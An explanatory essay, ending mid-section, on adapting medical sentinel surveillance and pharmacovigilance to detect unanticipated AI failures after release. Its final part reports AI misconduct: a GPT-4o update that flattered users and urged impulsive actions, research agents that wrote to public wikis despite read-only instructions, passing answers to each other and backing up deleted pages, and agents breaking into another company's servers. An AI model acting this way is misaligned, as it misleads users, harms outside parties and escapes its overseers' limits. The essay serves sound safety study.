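# Detecting unprecedented AI failures after deployment: methods from medical sentinel surveillance

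## Why tests before release miss new failures, and what sentinel surveillance is

Sentinel surveillance is a public health method in which epidemiologists closely watch a small number of clinics, laboratories, people or events, chosen because a health problem is likely to appear there early. Doctors also publish case reports on single unusual patients, and national agencies collect reports of suspected drug side effects. Together, these methods have repeatedly revealed conditions that nobody was testing for.

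AI developers have a similar problem. They test a system before release, and then the public uses it far more, and in far more ways, than the testers did. Some of the problems that appear after release are new failure modes, meaning distinct ways in which a system goes wrong rather than single instances. Medicine has had decades to develop methods for catching equivalent problems with drugs and diseases, and some of these methods carry over to AI better than others.

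### What an evaluation can find

An evaluation tests an AI system for a behaviour or ability that the testers have named in advance. Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer service chatbot is rude to angry customers. Its testers write 500 angry messages, feed them to the chatbot, and have a grader (a person or another AI model) mark each reply as rude or not against written criteria. This gives a rate, such as 4 rude replies in 500. If the chatbot also politely promises refunds that the company does not give, the grader marks those replies as not rude, and the promises go unnoticed in the test records because nobody is looking for them.

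If the testers sent 5,000 angry messages instead of 500, they would estimate rudeness more precisely but still learn nothing about refunds, because they decided before testing what would count as a failure.

People call a failure "unanticipated" in three different situations. In the first, the developer knows about the failure but not its rate. For example, testers have seen a chatbot give rude replies but cannot tell how often real customers will get them. In the second, the developer knows about the failure but not the setting in which it occurs, as when a chatbot that stays polite in every English test turns rude with customers who switch between two languages in one message. In the third, nobody has described the failure at all. For example, nobody thinks to test a chatbot's refund promises until someone reads one and checks it against company policy.

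Drug regulators make nearly the same distinctions. In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a new link between a product and a harm, and that is strong enough to justify an investigation but not to establish the link. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) extends the term to new aspects of a known link, such as a change in how often the harm occurs or in which age groups and countries it occurs.

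Whether a failure counts as new depends on how finely one describes failures. Someone who files the refund promises under "false statements", an old category, could conclude that nothing new had happened. A workable criterion is that a failure is unprecedented if nobody had built an evaluation to detect it when it first occurred. European drug law takes a similar approach. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines an adverse reaction as "unexpected" when its nature, severity or outcome does not fit the product's official summary. An assessor therefore compares the event with that summary, whether or not anyone was surprised by it.

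### What a clean record proves

Even for a failure that testers have named, a run of clean tests proves less than it seems to. Suppose the failure occurs with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

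p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the upper bound of a 95% confidence interval, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use it. Some of those surgeons were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper recommends the rule for any n above 30.

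The trials that companies run while developing a drug generally have no more than 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). If none of the 3,000 suffers a particular harm, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or one patient in a thousand. If a million people then took the drug, a thousand of them could suffer that harm, and this would still be consistent with the trial result. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in such a trial.

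The gap is wider for AI systems because they are used far more than they are tested. Suppose a model has passed 10,000 test runs without a certain kind of failure, and the public uses it a billion times a week. The bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures a week. To lower the bound to one failure a week, testers would need three billion runs without a failure, as many as three weeks of public use.

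The figure of 300,000 is an upper bound at this level of confidence, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises people who use the upper bound as a cautious estimate, because the inflated figure can lead to bad decisions later. It recommends being "candid" instead, by stating what one already knew about the risk and combining that with the clean record. A developer with good evidence that earlier versions of a model almost never failed in this way can reasonably expect far fewer than 300,000. The advice works less well for a failure nobody has described, because nobody has any prior knowledge of it to state.

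The bound also assumes that testing resembles real use and that the trials are independent, and testers often fail to meet these conditions. Drug trials tend to leave out the very young, the very old, people with several illnesses and people on other medicines, as Balendran and colleagues point out, and many of the AI medical devices that the US regulator has authorised have never been validated at more than one site. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 100 of the 10,000 test runs were in Swahili, the bound for Swahili is 3%. A setting with no test runs has no bound at all, which is a problem for a developer who knows of a failure but not the setting in which it will occur. Similarly, a failure that takes 200 messages to develop cannot appear in tests of one message each. Ten thousand small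 variations on fifty prompts also provide much less evidence than ten thousand unrelated prompts, because the trials are no longer independent.

The other condition is that somebody would recognise the failure on seeing it. If nobody has described a failure, a count of zero may only mean that nobody was looking for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, advises them to ask of any report of zero harms how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the study included, and how long it followed them. The chatbot's testers would have a poor answer to the question about methods, because their clean runs put a bound on rudeness but not on false refund promises. If a careful person had read all 10,000 replies with an open mind, the bound might also cover refund promises, but only as far as that reader knew the refund policy.

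More testing before release helps find rare failures, and testing in more settings helps find failures that occur only in certain settings. But much of the evidence about failures that nobody has described will come from use after release, so someone has to monitor that use.

### What "sentinel" means

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data, with prompt delivery of the results to people who can act on them. In this field, "sentinel" has at least three senses, and writers switch between them without saying so.

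In the textbook sense of sentinel surveillance, the sentinels are places. Jamison, Breman and colleagues' *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a World Bank handbook, describes a sentinel system as a prearranged sample of sources that agree to report all cases of "defined conditions". In the usual example, a network of family doctors reports its influenza cases, and epidemiologists use them to estimate the national trend. Oregon State University's *Surveillance* explains that health officials choose this design when they need good data but lack the resources to collect it everywhere.

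A sentinel can also be an event. *Measuring the quality of medical care* (Rutstein, Berenberg and colleagues, 1976) listed conditions in which a single case of disease, disability or untimely death would justify asking "Why did it happen?" Polio is on the list because vaccination prevents it, so one case is enough to show that immunisation has broken down somewhere. The practice was in use before it had this name. In the 1930s, investigators in New York City followed up every maternal death and had obstetricians judge the facts. Maternal deaths then fell rapidly, though new antibacterial drugs arrived in the same decade. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984, reprinted from 1983) applied the idea to workplace diseases. It listed 50 conditions, each of which had to have a documented agent, industry and occupation.

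So the occupational list covered conditions that medicine already understood. Tracking them could still reveal something new, because a familiar disease can have an unfamiliar cause. In one American state, officials who were tracking dermatitis among workers learned how hazardous fibre-reinforced plastics were. An AI developer could similarly list outcomes that should never happen, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) deleting a customer's files unasked, and investigate the cause each time one occurs. The developer would have to anticipate the outcome, but not how the agent might bring it about.

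In the loosest sense, a sentinel is an alert clinician who sees a patient that fits no pattern and tells someone. Some systems have tried to organise this kind of reporting. *Sentinel Physicians for the Environment* cites an Epidemic Observation Unit in Birmingham, England, in the mid-1950s, to which general practitioners systematically reported unusual clinical events. The AI counterpart is an alert observer, someone whose ordinary work or use of a system puts them in a position to see a new failure, such as a support agent who handles complaints about the refund chatbot.

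Surveillance can also be passive or active. In passive surveillance, a health authority waits for hospitals, clinics and others to send reports. This is cheap and covers a wide area, but the authority has little control over the quality or timing of the reports. In active surveillance, the authority's staff regularly contact doctors or the public to ask for information, which costs more but produces better information sooner. For a chatbot, a "report a problem" button under a reply is passive surveillance, while having staff read a sample of conversations every week is active surveillance.

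Most drug safety reporting is passive, and people can report a suspected harm without first establishing its cause. An adverse event is a harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report of a suspected adverse event from a health professional or a member of the public. The European Medicines Agency treats every spontaneous report as a suspicion about the drug, even when the sender names no cause, unless the sender specifically rules the drug out.

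Classical sentinel sites are poorly suited to finding new diseases. According to the handbook, sentinel surveillance is excellent for large problems but may miss "the early emergence of a new disease", which can begin anywhere. If sentinel clinics see 1% of a country's patients, there is about a 90% chance that none of ten early cases scattered at random will reach one. If a case does reach a sentinel clinic, the reporting form has no box for it. New diseases have mostly been discovered through looser channels, such as case reports, spontaneous reports and phone calls to health departments. Some public health systems now formally include these channels. MEASURE Evaluation's *Health Information System Strengthening* describes indicator-based surveillance, which collects predetermined data from the same trusted sources, alongside event-based surveillance, which takes in reports of any hazard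 from formal and informal sources as they arrive. These event-based reports have not yet been checked for reliability when they come in.

A similar idea in health care AI is called "algorithmovigilance". Peter Embí, then head of the Regenstrief Institute, an American medical research centre, modelled the word on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harm. Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement* reports that he used it in a talk and then in a 2021 commentary in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. Embí (2024) defines it as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care. According to the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), the reasoning is that an algorithm's performance changes when it is used with different data, in different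 settings and by different users.

Embí's early description of algorithmovigilance included unexpected effects, but much of the practice is narrower. Balendran and colleagues found that current monitoring consists mostly of statistical tests on quantities such as error rates, to detect drift from past performance. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* is a typical example. It tracks how well a model for predicting severe tooth loss performs from one survey to another, on measures chosen beforehand. This is useful, but it resembles a sentinel clinic that counts only the conditions listed on its form. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* takes a broader view of algorithmovigilance that includes safety events and users' complaints, where a failure nobody has described before might show up.

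### The chain from one odd case to action

A discovery through any channel requires six things to happen. If each independently had a 70% chance of happening, all six would happen about 12% of the time.

1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong. This is less automatic than it sounds. A customer who gets a false promise of a refund has, for the moment, only good news.

2. Someone sees that it is new, or at least that it is not what it looks like. Expertise is no guarantee. Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues cite a test of 67 physicians on a postgraduate course in lung pathology, more than half of them certified pathologists. Six recognised a straightforward slide of asbestosis. On "mystery" cases that had nothing to do with work, 75 to 80% got the diagnosis. Asbestosis was already in the textbooks, and most of these doctors simply did not suspect it.

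3. That person reports it to somebody who collects such reports. Physicians who spot an error in an AI system may have no effective way to do this, Balendran and colleagues warn.

4. Someone pools the reports. One strange case is an anecdote, and the doctor who saw it may never see another. European regulators keep suspected drug reactions from many countries in one database, EudraVigilance. When a dozen companies build products on the same AI model, complaints about it may go to a dozen different help desks.

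5. Someone tests the suspicion. The European procedure for signals has separate steps for checking that the evidence is good enough to pursue, ranking its urgency and assessing everything available on it. When the responsible committee asks a drug's manufacturer for more data, the company usually gets two months to reply and the committee takes 60 days to assess the answer. AI investigators have one advantage here, since they can often run the same system again on the same input.

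6. Someone acts. The European committee can ask for further studies, have the product information changed, or decide that routine monitoring is enough. The handbook quotes an old rule of the field from Foege, Hogan and Newton (1976): the reason to collect data on a disease is to control it, and if no action is going to follow, the collecting should not use up resources.

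## How medicine noticed conditions nobody was looking for

Most disease outbreaks come to light because a person reports them. In *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003) examined who had first alerted the authorities to the outbreaks behind 1,099 field investigations by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 1988 and 1999. Doctors and other healthcare providers had reported 270 of them (25%), infection control practitioners, who track infections in hospitals, 129 (12%), and health departments 335 (30%). Existing surveillance systems accounted for 55 (5%).

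The clinicians' share is probably an underestimate, because a doctor often phones the local health department, which then phones the CDC, and the investigators' trip report may mention only the second call. For 123 outbreaks, the source of the alert was unclear from the reports. CDC investigators also go only where a state or foreign health agency invites them, so the sample probably leans towards outbreaks that had puzzled local officials.

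Dato, Wagner and Fapohunda (2004) studied 43 outbreaks that the CDC's weekly bulletin described in 1999 and 2000. Information from the clinical health care system helped to detect 72% of them, according to the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), a review of American defences against biological attack. This measure is looser than Ashford's, because the "clinical system" includes pharmacists and laboratories, and a laboratory result can help to detect an outbreak without anyone having noticed anything odd. Dato and colleagues also looked at how five new diseases were first noticed: Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, AIDS, hantavirus pulmonary syndrome and SARS. In all five cases, an "astute" clinician or some other person had reported an unusual illness or cluster.

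In poorer countries the observers are more varied. Bruckner and Checchi (2011), in *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, could establish how 35 outbreaks were detected. Analysis of surveillance data found ten, health workers inside a surveillance system reported another ten, and the remaining fifteen alerts came from outside any system. A United Nations radio operator reported malaria in Afghanistan, and the Korean embassy in Myanmar reported a parasitic worm among Korean immigrants. In the Republic of Congo, a physician alarmed by patients with pox-like lesions sent photographs to colleagues in a city hospital, and the disease proved to be monkeypox. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its detection was 29 days.

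Even for food poisoning, which health departments have tracked for decades, they detect about 75% of outbreaks through complaints from consumers or healthcare providers, according to CDC's *Coordination of Multiple States and Federal Agencies*.

All of these studies include only outbreaks that somebody found, so we cannot use them to estimate the fraction that alert people miss. Most of the outbreaks were also of familiar diseases, so it helps to follow particular cases to see how people recognise something new and when they fail to.

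### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in November 1957 as Contergan, a sedative reputed to be completely harmless. The first problems appeared in adults. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that in October 1959 a neurologist named Voss diagnosed polyneuritis, a disorder affecting many nerves at once, in three patients who had taken the drug. In the winter of 1960–61 Leslie Florence, a family doctor in the Scottish town of Turriff, described nerve damage in a letter to the *British Medical Journal*. According to Med-Chi's *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence*, he and a junior assistant looked after 7,000 patients.

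Neither report was about babies. Physicians generally assumed that a drug could not cross the placenta unless it killed the mother, despite experiments that showed otherwise. Drug companies did not have to test their drugs in pregnant animals for birth defects.

The Sydney obstetrician William McBride started using thalidomide after a salesman visited him in September 1960. It stopped one patient's severe vomiting, and he made it his usual remedy for nausea in pregnancy. *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, a book extract by Jennifer Vanderbes on the website of the US National Endowment for the Humanities, reports that on 4 May 1961 McBride delivered a baby whose hands seemed to grow straight from the shoulders. The baby died of a bowel obstruction within a week. McBride delivered a second baby with nearly the same defects on 24 May and a third on 8 June.

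The hospital's ward nurses had already noticed a surge of miscarriages since the start of the year, many with malformed fetuses, and all the women were McBride's patients. The nurses told the night supervisor, who told McBride. The medical superintendent, John Newlinds, had also found that the hospital's malformation rate was three times the national average. He and his wife were marking the mothers' addresses with pins on a wall map, which they kept secret because a cluster around a nuclear reactor south of the city might have caused a panic. After the third birth, Newlinds noticed that the mothers all had the same doctor.

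McBride went through his patients' cards. He considered a shared illness and the reactor as causes, then saw that all three women had complained of nausea and that he had given all three thalidomide. Either the drug or whatever caused the nausea could have harmed the babies. He then read the manufacturer's brochure, found no sign that anyone had tested the drug for safety in pregnancy, and remembered Florence's letter. If the drug damaged adult nerves, he reasoned, it might damage an embryo too.

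When McBride phoned the company that sold the drug in Australia, the sales manager found the idea preposterous, reasoning that someone would have noticed such a problem in the years the drug had been on sale in England and elsewhere. Newlinds had the hospital pharmacy withdraw the drug that month, without waiting for the animal experiments McBride had proposed.

Two doctors in Germany described a new type of malformation in 1960, according to *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962), and in 1961 doctors in many places saw it becoming more common. In Hamburg it affected 0.17% of newborns, or about one in 600. Other malformations had not increased, so it is unlikely that doctors had just started to record birth defects more carefully.

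The paediatrician Widukind Lenz, who was investigating these births in Hamburg, got his clue from the nerve damage, as McBride had. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that one mother had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to an account from Sydney University Press, and he presented his findings in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961. He also had a graph in which the defects tracked sales of the drug with a lag of eight months. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reports that he had considered and rejected X-rays, television radiation, nuclear fallout and attempted abortions as causes.

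McBride's own warning, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1961), appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December. He put the usual rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5% and the rate of multiple severe abnormalities after thalidomide at almost 20%, but gave no count of babies or mothers. If he based the 20% on the three births alone, about fifteen women would have taken the drug. He ended by asking whether other readers had seen anything similar. Lenz (1962), replying under the same title, said he had seen 52 malformed infants. Lenz had to explain that Contergan and McBride's Distaval were the same drug, and he listed several more brand names.

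Four years passed between thalidomide's launch in Germany and Lenz's talk, and around 10,000 children were affected. In Sydney, the harm was noticed nine months after the salesman's visit, which is little longer than a pregnancy. One doctor there had given the drug to many women, and the same staff saw the births. In most places, the prescriptions and births were spread among people who never compared them.

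McBride did not remain a reliable detector of drug harms. He later claimed that another drug, Debendox, caused birth defects. In 1987 he faced an accusation of scientific fraud over that claim, and he lost his medical registration for a time.

### AIDS

CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), a short report in the agency's weekly bulletin of 5 June, described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare lung infection. Doctors had treated the men at three hospitals since October 1980, and two had died. All five were gay, and they did not know each other.

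*Pneumocystis* pneumonia was a known disease with a known treatment. These cases stood out because, in the United States, it occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems, and four of these men had previously been healthy. The fifth had recovered from Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that could have explained the pneumonia, but the postmortem found no trace of it. A doctor who knew how to treat the pneumonia but not who normally got it would have had no reason to report these cases.

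The CDC had a second clue, from its own drug service. Pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia, was not licensed in the United States, and doctors could get it only from the CDC. The employee who handled the requests had told the agency's scientists about orders for similar patients in New York. Because every order in the country went through one office, a person there could see a pattern that no single hospital could, even though nobody had set up the service to detect new diseases.

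The first report correctly flagged a problem without identifying it. Its editorial note suggested a fault in cellular immunity linked to a shared exposure, and discussed cytomegalovirus, a common virus that all five men carried, without reaching a conclusion. The doctors and a local CDC officer had submitted the report in early May, according to CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), so publication took about a month. The first peer-reviewed article appeared four months after the report.

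In July the CDC set up a task force, which wrote a case definition and began actively looking for cases. That work showed that the syndrome was new and spreading fast. By 1983, before anyone had published the discovery of the virus, the US Public Health Service could advise people on how to avoid transmission.

The report came eight months after doctors treated the first of these patients, but the virus had already been spreading in the United States for about a decade. Geneticists have since dated its arrival to around 1970. Doctors didn't recognise the disease sooner because infected people usually stay well for years.

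### Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome

On 30 October 1989, New Mexico's health department learned of three women with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Each finding has many possible causes, but the combination, at this severity, was strange enough that the women's doctors discussed the cases with each other. All three women turned out to be taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid that Americans bought without a prescription for insomnia and low mood.

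State and federal investigators quickly compared patients with healthy people in New Mexico. All 11 patients had used L-tryptophan, against 2 of the 22 healthy people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public on 11 November and sought a recall on 17 November, eighteen days after the first call. The CDC eventually counted more than 1,500 cases and over 30 deaths. Most patients had fallen ill from mid-1989 onwards, although investigators later found scattered earlier cases.

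People had taken L-tryptophan for years without an epidemic, which suggested that something about the product had changed. Investigators in Minnesota traced the pills to their makers and found that 29 of 30 patients had taken L-tryptophan from one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, compared with 21 of 35 users who had stayed well. The company had recently changed its production process, and chemists found contaminants in its product, though they never settled which one caused the disease. The doctors had identified the right product, but the harm came largely from one version of it. Investigators of an AI failure could face a similar problem if a developer changes a model without changing its name.

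### Intussusception after RotaShield

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The trials were therefore only weak evidence that the vaccine caused the condition, which the product information listed as a possible risk. In the terms used earlier, this was a known failure with an unknown rate.

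By 7 July 1999 the national system for spontaneous reports on vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception. Whether that was a lot depends on the background rate. About 51 infants in 100,000 were hospitalised with the condition each year, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose is therefore

1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 7/365 ≈ 15

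Only 12 of the 15 reported cases had begun within that week, so the reports showed no excess. But doctors report only a fraction of the events they see, so the true number was probably higher. Most of the cases had also followed the first of the three doses. The timing suggested a link to the vaccine but didn't prove one, since a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine if the child falls ill soon after it.

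After spontaneous reports raised the concern, the CDC checked health records that included unvaccinated infants, and the early results also suggested a link between the vaccine and intussusception. On 16 July it recommended postponing further doses, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. A later study of 429 infants with intussusception found that the risk rose more than twentyfold in the two weeks after the first dose. Overall, the vaccine caused roughly one case per 10,000 infants.

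### Clotting after COVID-19 vaccines

In early March 2021 Austria suspended a batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after a 49-year-old nurse died with a severe clotting disorder. The European Medicines Agency then had 30 reports of blood clots among nearly 5 million vaccinated people in Europe. That was no more than one would expect without a vaccine, so someone counting only clots could reasonably have stopped investigating.

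Hospital specialists looked at the patients more closely and found that some had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, along with very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. A shortage of platelets usually leads to bleeding. In Norway, doctors saw this combination in five health workers aged 32 to 54, seven to ten days after vaccination, when only about 130,000 people there had received this vaccine. By 15 March, Germany had seven cases of brain vein clots with low platelets among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one case of such clots would have been normal.

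A team in Greifswald, Germany, noticed that the condition resembled a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, and found the same kind of antibody in the patients' blood. On 7 April the European regulator listed the condition as a very rare side effect. Six days later American agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which also used an adenovirus to carry its genetic material, after six similar cases among 6.8 million doses.

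Noticing the condition took about ten weeks from the first use of AstraZeneca's vaccine outside trials, in January. The trials behind its European authorisation had included about 12,000 vaccinated people. If the condition affected one in 100,000 vaccinated people, there was about an 11% chance that even one case would occur in a group that size.

### Rofecoxib, which individual reports could not expose

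Merck launched rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller, in the United States in May 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people taking it were already at risk because of their age, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack saw no reason to suspect the drug.

The first strong evidence that rofecoxib might raise the risk of heart attacks came from VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis published in 2000. About 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. This was plausible because naproxen can reduce clotting, and without a placebo group the trial could not show whether rofecoxib had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it.

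A later Merck trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. It followed 2,586 people to see whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. Forty-six people on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events (1.50 events per 100 patients a year), compared with 26 on placebo (0.78). Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after launch. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

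### What makes a single case informative

The difference between these episodes is partly arithmetic. Let b be the chance of an outcome without the product, over some period, and r the chance with it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the share of cases among users that the product caused is

(r − b) / r = 1 − b/r

With McBride's figures, b is 1.5% and r is 20%, so the share is over 92%. It is probably higher, because the 1.5% covered all abnormalities and the 20% only multiple severe ones. For the German clots, where there were seven cases and one was expected, it is about 86%. For rofecoxib it is 48%, so about half of the clotting events among people taking the drug would have happened anyway, and doctors could not tell which ones.

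A doctor would not have noticed the extra cases by counting, either. With 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year, a doctor would expect 1.5 events, compared with 0.78 if none of them took it. Even then, about 18% of doctors with 100 such patients would see two or more.

A large harm can therefore go unnoticed. Rofecoxib caused about 72 extra events per 10,000 patients a year in APPROVe, while RotaShield caused about one per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The smaller harm was detected in under eleven months because the vaccine multiplied the rate of a rare event over a short period.

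Observers can reduce the background, b, by narrowing what they count. Counting only cases in the week after a vaccination, instead of the whole year, cuts it about fiftyfold. Counting only clots with low platelets, instead of all clots, cuts it further. This works only if someone has recorded the timing and the details. If the cases had been recorded only as "blood clot", the new condition would have been hidden among thousands of familiar clots.

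The usual rule is that single cases reveal harms that are striking, otherwise rare and quick to appear after exposure, while common or delayed harms need comparison groups. The part about delay seems to be the weakest, although delay reliably lets more people come to harm before anyone notices. Thalidomide's effects appeared months after the mother took the drug, and AIDS years after infection, yet a handful of patients revealed both. Extreme rarity can make up for a delay of even two decades, as with DES, a hormone that was linked to a rare vaginal tumour after a patient's mother recalled taking it in pregnancy.

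A short delay between an exposure and the first symptoms can also mislead. Parents often first notice signs of autism around the age at which children receive the MMR vaccine, which helped make the false claim that the vaccine causes autism believable.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If an agent deletes a customer's files unasked, that one case is worth investigating, because files rarely disappear on their own. But a single lonely user is not evidence that a chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier. Detecting that effect would require comparing users with similar people who do not use the chatbot.

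| Condition | How it came to light | Cases at recognition | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth defects from thalidomide | Obstetrician and ward staff in Sydney; paediatrician in Hamburg | 3 babies in Sydney; 46 mothers questioned in Germany | 4 years from the German launch; 9 months from McBride's first contact with the drug |
| AIDS | Hospital doctors in Los Angeles; requests for pentamidine | 5 | 8 months from the first reported patient's treatment; about a decade from the virus's arrival |
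| Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome | Doctors who alerted a state health department | 3 | Several months from the start of the main wave |
| Intussusception after RotaShield | Spontaneous reports, then health records | 15 | Under 11 months from licensing |
| Clots with low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine | Spontaneous reports and hospital specialists | 5 in Norway; 7 in Germany | About 10 weeks from first use outside trials |
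| Heart attacks and strokes from rofecoxib | Randomised trials | 72 events in APPROVe: 46 on the drug, 26 on placebo | Over 5 years from launch to withdrawal; about a year to the first trial evidence |

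## How unanticipated AI failures have come to light so far

Published records of three recent AI failures are detailed enough to show who noticed what, and when. All three failures involve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing posted thousands of messages on other people's websites, and agents in a security test broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

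OpenAI had not released these agents to the public, so strictly speaking they failed before deployment. But they acted on outsiders' systems, and outsiders did much of the detecting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

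OpenAI's 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the pre-launch checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. Expert testers also talked informally with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

These testers are the first people known to have noticed the problem, though some took it for a change in tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release checks measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on good metrics from real users rather than on a vague complaint from a few experts.

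The A/B test results were less independent of the training than they looked. One change in this update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of data in the A/B test. Users are likely to press thumbs-up after a compliment, so both the training and the test favoured a model that pleases people in the moment. This made the test bad at revealing that the training had gone wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

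After the update reached everyone, users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The detection lag, the time between a failure's first occurrence and its recognition as something new, was three days counted from the start of the rollout. It was longer counted from the testers' first conversations with the model, but OpenAI did not say when those took place.

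Detection was fast because the change reached a huge number of people at once, and they could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. They could also see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, unlike the contaminants in L-tryptophan pills, which buyers could not see. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users first had to work out that something had changed.

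Whether the failure was unprecedented is debatable. It was more like a known disease missing from the reporting form than a new disease. Sycophancy already had a name, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process.

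On the day of the post-mortem, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the human testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests (Willison, 2025). OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. We don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' unease in April should have counted for a lot if this was the only update they had complained about, but for little if they had complained about them all.

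### The wiki incident

In the spring of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents had a timed research task in which they had to answer a series of questions, usually five, using the web. They were supposed to only read websites, but they found a way to write to them and passed each other answers on public wikis, which visitors can edit. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) pieced this together from the agents' posts. They could not see the agents' internal reasoning, which only OpenAI has, and they do not know whether the task was part of training or testing.

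The first known attempt to edit a wiki was on 11 May. On 24 May agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. At first they posted lists of links. On 2 June a moderator noticed these and removed them as spam, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). This was a sensible reading, since posts full of links on a neglected website usually are spam.

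Activity rose sharply from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents now addressed one another directly, pooled their answers, and made backup copies when the moderator deleted pages. Some signed themselves with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026).

On 21 June, the wiki received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The agents stopped posting the next day, after doing so on 26 of the previous 30 days, and came back only briefly on 1 and 2 July.

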